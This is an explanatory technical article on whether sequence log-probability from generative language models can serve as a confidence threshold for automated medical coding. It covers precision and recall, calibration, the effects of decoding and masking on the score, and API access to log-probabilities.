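# Confidence thresholds for generative medical coding: precision, recall and the reliability of sequence log-probability

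## Medical coding by text generation and the reason for a confidence threshold

Medical coding turns what a clinician has written about a patient into standard codes for diagnoses, procedures or causes of death. Hospitals, insurers, drug regulators and statistical offices need the codes because free text is hard to count or bill from. Clinical coders read each record and choose codes from a published list that may have tens of thousands of entries. Language models can now do part of this work by generating the codes as text, but they get many wrong, so users have to decide which codes a person should still check.

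### The codes and who uses them

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes, covers diagnoses and causes of death. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the eleventh revision at more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, with 132 countries at some stage of adopting it. Most research on automated coding still uses older revisions. The American clinical version of the tenth, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 codes by the count of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*

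In a US hospital, these codes directly affect payment. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the doctor writes a summary when the patient leaves, coders assign ICD codes from the record, and the hospital groups the relevant codes into a Diagnosis Related Group, a category with its own payment rate.

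Death certificates need one further step, in which WHO rules determine the underlying cause of death. The certifying doctor records a chain of events from the immediate cause (cardiac arrest, say) back to whatever began it. *A Deep Artificial Neural Network−Based Model ...* (Falissard et al., 2020) includes an example of a French certificate whose chain leads back to type 2 diabetes with multiple complications.

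American doctors bill for their services using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list of codes owned by the American Medical Association (AMA). Robeznieks reports in *CPT code set keeps pace with health care technology, innovation* that the list has more than 11,000 codes. For 2027 the AMA added 299 codes, revised 74 and deleted 80, so a model trained on the previous year's list is slightly out of date every January.

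Drug companies and regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) to record side effects and other medical events, both in trials and after a product goes on sale. The American and European drug regulators, the FDA and the EMA, require it for adverse event reports, as O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) explain in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. Its terms are arranged in five levels. Version 26.1 had 26,180 "preferred terms" and 87,592 more specific terms beneath them, according to *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*. Coding means matching an investigator's own words to a MedDRA term. In an FDA example from *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking" all map to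 the preferred term *Pain in hip*.

One word in a hospital note can change the code assigned to a diagnosis. The ICD-10-CM codes for "Acute systolic heart failure. Type 2 diabetes without complications." are I50.21 and E11.9. The first code would be I50.31 if the doctor had written "acute diastolic", or I50.22 for "chronic systolic".

### Scoring a list or writing the answer

Most automated coders have been classifiers, which read the note, score every code in a fixed list, and output the codes whose scores pass a cut-off that developers tuned on held-out data. A generative model has no such list of scores. It writes its answer one token (a unit of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a whole code) at a time, and a program then extracts the codes from the text.

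A model can generate a code's title or another identifier instead of the code itself. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* (Coutinho, Correia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small LLaMA model to write the code's title in Portuguese. Constrained decoding limits the model at each step to tokens that can still lead to a valid title. *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces identifiers in which related diseases share their first tokens. For example, I50.21 becomes the path 40, 109, 0 and I50.31 becomes 40, 109, 1. Its decoder is also constrained, so it cannot produce a nonexistent code, but it can easily produce the wrong one.

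Accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer generation over classification. Coutinho and colleagues worked with 843,103 Portuguese certificates and 3,644 distinct codes. Their generative model found the exact underlying cause for 80.6 percent of test certificates, against 81.1 percent for the same model retrained as a classifier. Wang, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records. They measured micro-F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model writes wrong codes or omits right ones. Small models scored 3.0 at best when only prompted. After training on coded records, the better one scored 58.7, close to the 59.6 of PLM-ICD, a strong classifier.

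The generative approach is attractive because it is flexible. Coutinho and colleagues needed considerably less time to train the generative version, and it could also code the contributing causes of death without any change to its architecture. It can even write the title of a code that never occurred in its training data, but this has so far been of little use in practice. Among 71 later certificates with such codes, the model got one right.

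Generation looks weakest on rare codes. A classifier scores every code, however unlikely, but a generative model has to produce the code itself. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that it can omit a rare code even when the note contains the evidence. In the MIMIC-IV data that Cheng and colleagues used, 11,279 of some 16,000 codes appeared ten times or fewer in training. Their best method scored a micro-F1 of about 4 on those codes and 63 on the 444 most common.

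A model that is right four times in five overall may be right nearly always on some records and hardly ever on others. The Portuguese model found the exact code for 90.7 percent of cancer deaths but only 44.1 percent of deaths from external causes such as accidents and violence. If a confidence score for each code could be used to separate the safe cases from the doubtful ones, a statistical office could accept the safe ones as they are.

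### What a wrong code costs

A wrong code on a claim leads to a wrong payment. Gan and colleagues cite an estimate that coding errors and efforts to improve coding quality cost the United States $25 billion a year, and note that the law may treat some errors as fraud. Small errors matter especially in CPT, because one wrong digit in a code such as 99213 makes it the code for a different procedure. Wang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) therefore show the confidence for each code in *CPTCoder* but leave the final choice to a human coder.

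A missing code is harder to notice than a wrong one, since there is nothing on the page to question. *CoLa-ICD* (2026), a study of rare codes, links them to precise clinical detail that common codes miss, and therefore to fair care and accurate billing. In drug safety, if three reports of the same reaction are coded under three different terms, each term shows one case and nobody sees a pattern.

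Random coding errors partly cancel out in mortality statistics, but systematic errors bias them. The errors that Coutinho and colleagues found are systematic, and a common one involves the catch-all codes ending in 9, which cover conditions "not otherwise specified". Errors are also more frequent for people who died before the age of 25, for whom the model's accuracy was about 53 percent. This group is too small to change the national average much, but a researcher studying deaths among the young would be working with codes that are wrong almost half the time.

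A user may reasonably ask for 97 or 99 percent accuracy on codes that no human will check, even though human coders are typically less accurate. Gan and colleagues report a median accuracy of 83.2 percent across thirty-two British studies of human coding, with a range from 50 to 98 percent and inconsistent definitions of accuracy. The higher standard makes sense because a model can repeat the same mistake on every similar record, and nobody reviews an automatically accepted code to catch the error. The user can also send each doubtful record to the coder who would have handled it anyway.

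Suppose an office receives 100,000 certificates and its model codes 81 percent of them correctly. Full automation would put 19,000 wrong codes into the statistics. If the office can instead pick out 60,000 certificates on which the model is 99 percent right, it accepts 600 wrong codes and sends the other 40,000 certificates to its coders. At 97 percent, it would accept 1,800 wrong codes. The coders would do a good deal of unnecessary checking, since in the 99 percent case the model had already coded 21,600 of their 40,000 certificates correctly.

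The same trade-off appears in real systems. *RadAnnotate* (2026) applied thresholds to a model that labels findings and anatomy in radiology reports. For one type of finding, a stricter threshold raised the share of correct labels from 92.7 to 97.8 percent, while the share of cases that the model handled alone fell from 98.8 to 64.6 percent. For one type of anatomical label, the stricter threshold raised the share of correct labels only to 94.1 percent, so some targets may be unreachable with a given model and confidence score.

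Gan and colleagues propose this division of labour for hospital coding too, accepting codes automatically when the model is confident and sending the rest to an expert. They doubt that full automation is near. None of six classifiers from a 2023 benchmark got the complete set of codes right for more than 1.1 percent of MIMIC hospital stays, whereas human coders did so for 54 percent in a British study of 50 stays. The comparison is rough because the patients were different and MIMIC's are unusually ill, but the gap is very wide.

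### Selective prediction and how to measure it

This arrangement is generally called selective prediction. The system accepts a model's output only when its confidence score passes a threshold, and defers the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two functions. The function f(x) gives the model's answer for an input x, and g(x) equals 1 if the system accepts that answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the probability that g(x) = 1, or the share of cases that go through without human review. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases. If a wrong code counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, selective risk is one minus precision.

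Precision is the share of accepted codes that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct codes that the system both outputs and accepts. A code counts as correct if it matches the reference code, which usually comes from a human coder, so any mistakes in the reference carry over into both measures. Where every record has exactly one code, as with the underlying cause of death, recall equals coverage times precision. A stricter threshold can raise precision but never recall, because it only removes codes from the accepted set.

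The score itself has two further properties, calibration and ranking quality. Calibration is how closely the stated probability matches the observed frequency of being right, so nine in ten codes with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Ranking quality is how reliably correct outputs score above incorrect ones, whatever the numerical values. A score can do well on one and fail on the other, as ten invented predictions show. Each row gives one record, and the last three columns give the result if the threshold is set at that row's score, so that the system accepts that row and every row above it.

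| Score | Code written | Reference code | Correct? | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | C45.0 | C45.0 | yes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.98 | E11.9 | E11.9 | yes | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.97 | I50.21 | I50.21 | yes | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.96 | G46.2 | G46.2 | yes | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.95 | I50.22 | I50.22 | yes | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.94 | I63.9 | I63.9 | yes | 60% | 100% | 60% |
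| 0.93 | I50.31 | I50.31 | yes | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.92 | I50.21 | I50.31 | no | 80% | 88% | 70% |
| 0.91 | E11.9 | E11.65 | no | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| 0.90 | I50.22 | I50.21 | no | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The ranking is perfect because every correct code scores above every wrong one, but the scores are poorly calibrated. They average 0.945, although only seven of the ten codes are correct, and the three wrong codes all score between 0.90 and 0.92. A user who read the scores as probabilities and accepted every code from 0.90 up would expect at least 90 percent precision but get 70 percent. If the user first checked the scores against known answers, they would set the threshold at 0.93 and accept seven codes without an error.

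The opposite failure is also possible. If all ten predictions scored 0.70, the score would match the overall success rate exactly but be useless for choosing among them, because any threshold would accept all ten or none.

Researchers often summarise ranking quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the table it is 1. AUC-ROC needs careful interpretation in coding because it depends on which incorrect items are included. Gan and colleagues point out that PLM-ICD has an AUC-ROC above 95 percent on MIMIC, yet its mean average precision, which averages precision over many thresholds, stays below 70 percent. The gap arises because a very large number of codes plainly do not apply to any given note. If a note has 10 correct codes among 10,000 candidates, a threshold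 that admits just 1 percent of the wrong ones produces about 100 errors alongside at most 10 correct codes. For a generative coder, the relevant comparison is harder because it includes only the codes the model wrote, where a typical error is I50.31 in place of I50.21.

A generative model can provide a possible confidence score with almost no extra computation. It assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, the sequence log-probability, gives one score for the whole code. Some systems already sort their work by some kind of confidence value; one design for French death certificates sends those with low confidence to human coders. Whether the sequence log-probability is good enough to decide which codes can skip human review depends first on what it measures.

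## How a sequence log-probability is computed

### From raw scores to the probability of a code

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token i has the raw score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

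where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model is coding a case of acute systolic heart failure, I50.21, and has already written "I50." The next digit gives the type of heart failure, with 2 for systolic, 3 for diastolic and 9 for unspecified. Let the raw scores of these digits be 3, 1 and −1, with all other tokens scoring far lower. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 23.17, so the digit 2 has a probability of 20.09 / 23.17 = 0.867. The digit 3 has 0.117 and the 9 has 0.016. Only the differences between raw scores matter, so scores of 103, 101 and 99 would give the same probabilities.

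The model adds the chosen digit to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Each probability therefore depends on the record, x, and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these token probabilities, and its logarithm is their sum:

log p(y|x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sequence log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to each token in its answer. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) counts it among the most widely used confidence scores for generated text. Programs add logarithms because a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The sum is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer.

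With invented probabilities for the other four tokens, the calculation for I50.21 looks like this:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.980 | −0.0202 |
| 50 | 0.950 | −0.0513 |
| . | 0.999 | −0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.867 | −0.1427 |
| 1 | 0.920 | −0.0834 |
| Whole code | 0.742 | −0.2986 |

A real calculation should also include the end-of-sequence token. Without it, an unfinished code always scores at least as high as any code that extends it. In this example, the first four tokens alone, I50.2, would score 0.806.

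### Sums, averages and the weakest token

There are several ways to combine the token probabilities into one score. In the formulas below, pₜ is the probability of the t-th token and L is the number of tokens.

| Score | Formula | Value for I50.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | Σ log pₜ | −0.299 (a probability of 0.742) |
| Length-normalised mean | (1/L) Σ log pₜ | −0.060 (a geometric mean of 0.942) |
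| Average token probability | (1/L) Σ pₜ | 0.943 |
| Weakest token | min pₜ | 0.867 |

The usual reason for dividing by length, which Lin and colleagues also give, is that longer answers otherwise tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.98, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.90 and one of 25 tokens gets 0.60. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the first and reject the second, although every token in both had the same probability. The problem hardly arises for bare codes, which are all about the same length. When two outputs have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean rank them the same way. The problem does arise for code titles, which range from two or three words to a whole line.

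The lower score for a long title may not be a mistake. If each of 25 tokens has probability 0.98, the model assigns a 40 percent probability to writing something else somewhere in the title. A well-trained coding model should seldom produce this pattern, because once the first words of a title have settled which disease it is, the remaining tokens should have probabilities near 1 and barely lower the score. If each code has exactly one permitted title, the product of the token probabilities is the model's probability for that code and needs no correction. Dividing the log-probability by length makes more sense for free text, where many wordings of the same answer share the probability.

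Averaging can also hide a single uncertain token. If a code has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.999 and one deciding digit with 0.5, the product is 0.50, which correctly reflects the model's uncertainty about that digit. The geometric mean is 0.93 and the average token probability is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 on either average would accept the code. In medical coding, the uncertain token is often the one that matters, such as the digit that distinguishes systolic from diastolic heart failure.

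The weakest-token score detects this case, with a value of 0.5, but it misses uncertainty that builds up over many tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, but their weakest-token score is still 0.9.

Researchers can test the two approaches on computer programs, because software can check whether a generated program works. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used AUC-ROC to compare how well several scores rank working programs above faulty ones on 1,055 Python problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the probability of the weakest token reached 0.762 and the geometric mean 0.580. The weakest token also did better for two smaller Gemini models, but slightly worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Averaging dilutes a doubtful token more in a program than in a medical code, because a program has far more tokens. The results support trying the weakest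 token on medical codes, but do not show that it will outperform the geometric mean on them.

Average token probability has also been a poor guide to whether generated code is correct. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 complete thousands of lines of code. Only 52 percent of the completions with an average above 90 percent passed their tests. Averaging is only one possible cause, since a model can also assign a high probability to every token in a wrong completion.

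Two further scores use the tokens that the model did not write. The probability margin is the gap between the most likely and second most likely token, averaged over the answer:

(1/L) Σ (pₜ,₁ − pₜ,₂)

For the fourth token of I50.21 the gap is 0.867 − 0.117 = 0.750. The other score measures how widely the probability spreads over the K most likely tokens. Bouchard and colleagues first rescale those K probabilities so that they add up to 1, giving q₁ to q_K, and then calculate

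1 + (Σ qₖ log qₖ) / log K

at each position. The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all K are equally likely. For the same fourth token, with K = 3, it is 0.60. They then take either the average or the lowest value over the whole answer. Both the margin and this score require the probabilities of alternative tokens, which some commercial services do not provide.

### Temperature, sampling and beam search

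Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens using the model's probabilities. It can change the score by altering those probabilities or by altering which answers the program finds.

Temperature alters the probabilities. The program divides every raw score by a number T before it applies the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For the same model and record, the digit 2 in the example has a probability of 0.867 at T = 1, 0.982 at T = 0.5 and 0.665 at T = 2. Some software reports probabilities from before temperature scaling and some from after it, so a threshold set on one kind will not carry over to the other.

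In top-k sampling, the program keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one at random. Nucleus sampling does the same with the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. Such truncation can change the ranking of complete answers, because the share of probability discarded varies from step to step. Lin and colleagues argue that the ranking stays intact, which would be true if the program discarded the same share whatever the answer.

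An example with k = 2 shows how rescaling can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.5 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the two most likely continuations have probabilities 0.50 and 0.45. After B, they have 0.55 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 is spread over many other tokens. Under the model's original probabilities, the best answer starting with A has probability 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, and the best starting with B has 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. After rescaling, the A answer has 0.29 and the B answer has 0.41. A program can avoid this problem by sampling from the truncated probabilities and computing the score from the original ones.

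Beam search can find a more probable sequence than greedy decoding without changing the token probabilities. Greedy decoding, the simplest method, takes the most likely token at every step, so it can discard an opening that leads to a more probable sequence. Suppose a model gives the opening "I50" a probability of 0.55 and "I11", for hypertensive heart disease, 0.45. After "I50", the most likely of several endings is ".21", with a probability of 0.40. After "I11", the ending ".0" has a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding returns I50.21, with a score of 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. A beam search of width 2 keeps both openings and returns I11.0, with a score of 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43.

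The search returns an n-best list of the highest-scoring answers it found, each with its score. Unlike a single score, the list shows how far the best code scores above the next one. Repeated sampling can also produce a list, but it may return the same code several times or miss a likely one by chance.

### Probabilities before and after masking

Constrained decoding needs the most care because it can make a doubtful code look certain. At each step, the program masks invalid tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A score can use the probabilities from before or after masking.

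Suppose the model has written "I50." and gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.93. No code begins with I50.5, so the program masks that digit. The model gave 0.060 to the digit 2, 0.003 to the digit 3, and practically nothing to any other valid digit. Rescaling the valid digits to sum to 1 raises the probability of the 2 to 0.060 / 0.063 = 0.95. A user who sees only the rescaled figure would think the model was confident in the 2, although it had put 93 percent of its probability on a code that does not exist.

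If only one token is valid at some step, masking sets its probability to exactly 1, whatever the model originally gave it. These forced tokens are common towards the end of a title, when only one title in the list still fits. Length normalisation then favours long titles, which can contain more forced tokens. A title with one token at 0.5 and 19 forced tokens has a geometric mean of 0.97. With only one forced token, the geometric mean would be 0.71, although the product is 0.5 in both cases.

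The exact relation between the two scores is simple. If Vₜ is the total probability of all valid tokens at step t before masking, then

log p(after) = log p(before) − Σₜ log Vₜ

A system can therefore store the last sum as a separate warning. When it is close to zero, the mask made little difference because the model was already writing valid codes. A strongly negative sum means the mask pushed the model away from what it would otherwise have written. The cause may be harmless, such as a different spelling or a synonym for the official title, so a low score before masking does not prove that the code is wrong.

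### The Portuguese recipe

The death-certificate model of Coutinho and colleagues generates titles instead of codes, and combines sampling, constrained decoding, length normalisation and temperature. The model is LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, and the team ran it on its own premises because the certificates are confidential. The prompt contains the certificate's text, the deceased's age and sex, and any autopsy report or clinical bulletin.

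For each certificate, the program samples ten valid titles independently, drawing each token from the ten most likely. It adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each title and divides by their number. Finally, it applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 to these means, and gives every code outside the sample a probability of zero. For a code c with the mean m(c), the probability is

P(c) = exp(m(c) / 0.01) / Σₖ exp(m(k) / 0.01)

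where the sum runs over the sampled titles.

Suppose the sample contains two different titles, with mean log-probabilities per token of −0.02 and −0.05. Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 gives −2 and −5, whose exponentials are 0.1353 and 0.0067. Normalizing these gives the first code 95 percent and the second 5 percent. With a temperature of 1, the split would be 51 to 49, because means per token lie so close together. Some sharpening is needed to tell the codes apart, but Coutinho and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.01.

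This choice can make the result much more decisive than the model's own probabilities. If both titles in the example are 25 tokens long, the products of their token probabilities are 0.61 and 0.29, a split of 68 to 32. Dividing the sum by L and then by 0.01 raises each product to the power 100/L, which is the fourth power for 25 tokens and changes the split to 95 to 5. The user would need certificates with known codes to find out whether 95 or 68 percent is closer to the truth.

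The recipe can even reverse the ranking of titles of different lengths. Suppose one title has 5 tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.45, and another has 20 tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.30. Their mean log-probabilities are −0.160 and −0.060, so the recipe ranks the longer title first and gives it more than 99.9 percent, although the model gave it a lower probability. It is unknown how often this happens on real certificates. The model's good overall accuracy suggests that it does little harm to the choice of code, but it could still distort the confidence score.

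The final probability also depends only on the differences between the sampled titles' mean log-probabilities. Means of −0.52 and −0.55 would again give 95 to 5, even though the model was much less sure of its tokens. If all ten samples contain the same title, that code gets a probability of 1 whatever its log-probability. A user who wants to defer doubtful certificates therefore needs the original log-probability as well. Coutinho and colleagues do not specify whether the method uses token probabilities from before or after masking, which would also be useful to know.

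On the 84,292 test certificates, the retrained classifier assigned the correct full code slightly more often than the generative model (81.1 percent against 80.6), but the generative model led by 0.1 percentage points at the two coarser levels of the classification. It found the right block, the first three characters of the code, for 85.7 percent of certificates, against 85.6 for the classifier, and the right chapter for 92.5 percent, against 92.4. About a quarter of the generative model's errors were in the right block and wrong only in the characters that follow.

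These accuracies concern only the code that the recipe ranks first, and they would be the same whether every top-ranked code had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Coutinho and colleagues did use the probabilities to build sets of candidate codes for human coders and to estimate how common each cause of death was.

### Which models return token log-probabilities

An office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, as the Portuguese team did, can record the probability of every token. Hugging Face's text-generation server returns the log-probabilities of output tokens when the user turns on one setting, according to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*. Companies that host such models may offer them too. For example, LangChain documents a parameter for requesting them from Fireworks.

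The leading commercial models offer much less access to log-probabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced in its *Changelog* that the model does not support them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities from any call in which the model reasons before it answers. This also rules out GPT-6.1 Sol, because its reasoning cannot be turned off. The restriction does not apply to GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra when they are set to run without reasoning.

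An API that accepts requests for log-probabilities may not return usable ones. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers testing earlier OpenAI models could get the log-probability of each token that GPT-5.2 wrote, but requesting two or more alternatives at each position caused a server error. They could have used these values to compute a sum or find the weakest token, but not to compute a margin. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels got an empty list whenever the output had to follow a fixed format. A medical coder would usually want both a constrained answer and a score.

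*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, but Google has since withdrawn them from its 3.x models. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* found that log-probability requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had worked before, now failed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault, and was told that it is intended and that no 3.x model returns log-probabilities any more. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the other thread had lost them there too. The reply does not cover Gemini 4.

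Anthropic offers an interface for calling its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the log-probability field in the response empty.

A hospital or statistical office that builds its review process on this score therefore depends on a feature that a commercial provider can remove when it releases a new model. An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids that risk, and can also choose the formula and record the probabilities before and after masking.

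## Why the log-probability can differ from the chance of being right

A sequence log-probability measures how likely the model was to write one exact string of tokens, but the user wants to know how likely the code is to be correct. Lin and colleagues point out that the score only estimates whether the text follows the prompt "according to the training data". For a model trained on coded records, that is roughly the chance that a coder would have written this string for this record.

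A string's log-probability can differ from the chance that its code is right because several strings can express the same code, and a string can contain much besides the code. The model's probability for a code may also differ from how often that code is right. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) makes the same distinction for medical images and treats getting from a string's probability to a decision's probability as a separate inference step.

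If the log-probability is off by the same amount on every record, moving the threshold can correct for it. Errors that vary from record to record are more harmful because they can give a wrong code a higher log-probability than a right one.

### Several ways to write one code

Suppose a model without a fixed output format codes a record of uncomplicated type 2 diabetes. It gives "E11.9" a probability of 0.45, "E119" 0.30, and "E11.9 (type 2 diabetes)" 0.15. All three mean the same code, so the model's probability for that code is 0.90, but the best single string scores only 0.45. On another record, a wrong code might have only one likely spelling, with a probability of 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would then accept that wrong code and defer E11.9, which is correct.

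The probability of a code c is the sum over all the strings that express it:

P(c|x) = Σ p(s|x), over all strings s with B(s) = c

Here B is a function that maps each string to its meaning. The formula comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which includes "Paris" and "It's Paris" as example answers to the same question. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum by drawing many answers and counting how often each meaning occurs, because nobody can list every possible string. In medical coding, B can be a short program that removes dots and descriptions.

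Splitting a code's probability among several wordings can only lower the score, because one string can never be more probable than all the strings for its code combined. The size of the drop depends on how many plausible wordings the code has, so it varies between codes.

Constrained decoding allows only one wording for each disease, but it does not credit a removed synonym's probability to the disease it names. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to the official title of the right disease, 0.45 to a synonym and 0.10 to the title of a different disease, and the three begin with different tokens. Constrained decoding removes the synonym and rescales the two titles to 0.82 and 0.18, although the model had given the right disease 0.90 in total. Fine-tuning on records that always use the official title works better, because the model then gives the synonym little probability.

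### Lists of codes and their order

A hospital stay usually needs several codes, and a model has to write them in some order. If the order does not matter, the probability of a set Y is the sum over every order π in which the model could write it, as Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models*, set out:

P(Y|x) = Σ p(π(Y)|x), over all orders π

Suppose a model gives one set of four codes a probability of 1 and spreads that probability evenly over the 24 possible orders. Each order then gets 1/24, or 0.042. With eight codes there are 40,320 orders, and each gets 0.000025. The score therefore falls as the list gets longer, even though the set of codes still has a probability of 1. Averaging over the codes reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the geometric mean per code is 0.71 for two codes, 0.45 for four and 0.27 for eight.

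An even split like this is the extreme case. *Order Matters* (2015) describes a model trained on five-word phrases in which every word carried its position number, so any of the 120 orders conveyed the same phrase. The model could use any order, but it settled on the forward order, the backward order and slight variations of the two. Using a consistent order in the training data can remove the problem. Madaan and colleagues note that if two labels always appear in one order in the training data, the reverse order gets a probability near zero. Cheng and colleagues sort each record's codes into a fixed order before training.

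A fixed order makes the score of the whole list meaningful, but the probability of each code is still hard to interpret. At every step, the softmax divides a total probability of 1 among all the candidates, even if a dozen codes apply. If two codes certainly apply and either is equally likely to come first, the first one written scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. Even with a fixed order, each code's score is the probability that it comes next, given the codes already written, which differs from the probability that it applies.

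Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters gave to labels at each step of tasks such as listing the emotions in a tweet. The larger and fine-tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single label at each step, and often almost none on the label they would write next. On the tweets, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the second one written in 48 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model. A medical code's probability could therefore be low at one step and near 1 at the next, and neither value is good evidence of whether the code applies.

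### Tokens that carry no coding decision

Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on 20 July 1969. A model might repeat the date and mention Buzz Aldrin, and the probabilities of those words count towards the score although they hardly affect whether the answer is right. A medical coding model's output can contain similar material, such as field names, a record number or a phrase copied from the note as evidence.

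Field names that never change have probabilities close to 1 and barely affect the sum. Text that could have been worded differently does more harm. In this invented example, both models' outputs contain a code and a supporting phrase:

| Record | Probability of the code | Probability of the phrase | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 |

The whole-output score ranks B above A, although the code in A is much safer. Extra tokens always lower the summed log-probability, by an amount that has little to do with the code, but they can raise a length-normalised score.

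Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each token a weight. They prompt the model to assess whether its own answer is correct, discard the assessment, and base the weights on the model's attention to each token while generating that assessment. The score is Σ wₜ log pₜ, where the weights wₜ add up to 1. If a medical coding model has a fixed output format, a simpler option is to use a program to find the code field and add up the log-probabilities of only the tokens inside it.

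This works only if the model makes its decision in that field. If the output is "Acute systolic heart failure, I50.21", the model chose the type of heart failure when it wrote "systolic", so the digits after it are close to certain and a score based only on them would be too high. In the format that Cheng and colleagues use, the model also decides whether to add another code by writing either a separator or an end marker after each one. Leaving these tokens out of the score doesn't harm judgements about the codes already written, but it discards evidence about whether the list is complete.

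### What training rewards

Even if every code had exactly one spelling, its probability would be useful only if training had made it realistic. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. This loss rewards calibration. Imagine 100 training records that look alike to the model, 70 of them coded as systolic heart failure and 30 as diastolic. If the model gives systolic a probability of q, its average loss is

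−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, against 0.93 at q = 0.95, so overconfidence has a cost.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. If a model were right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence was 70 percent, it could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its most likely answer in those cases. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They conjecture that pre-training makes most of these adjustments when they are easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

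They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the small ones. Many instruction-tuned versions were not, and most of those were overconfident.

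Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, appears to worsen calibration. In experiments on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the original and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. This is encouraging for medical coding models fine-tuned on reference codes. However, the experiments added up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning, so they do not show that the probability of a single string is calibrated.

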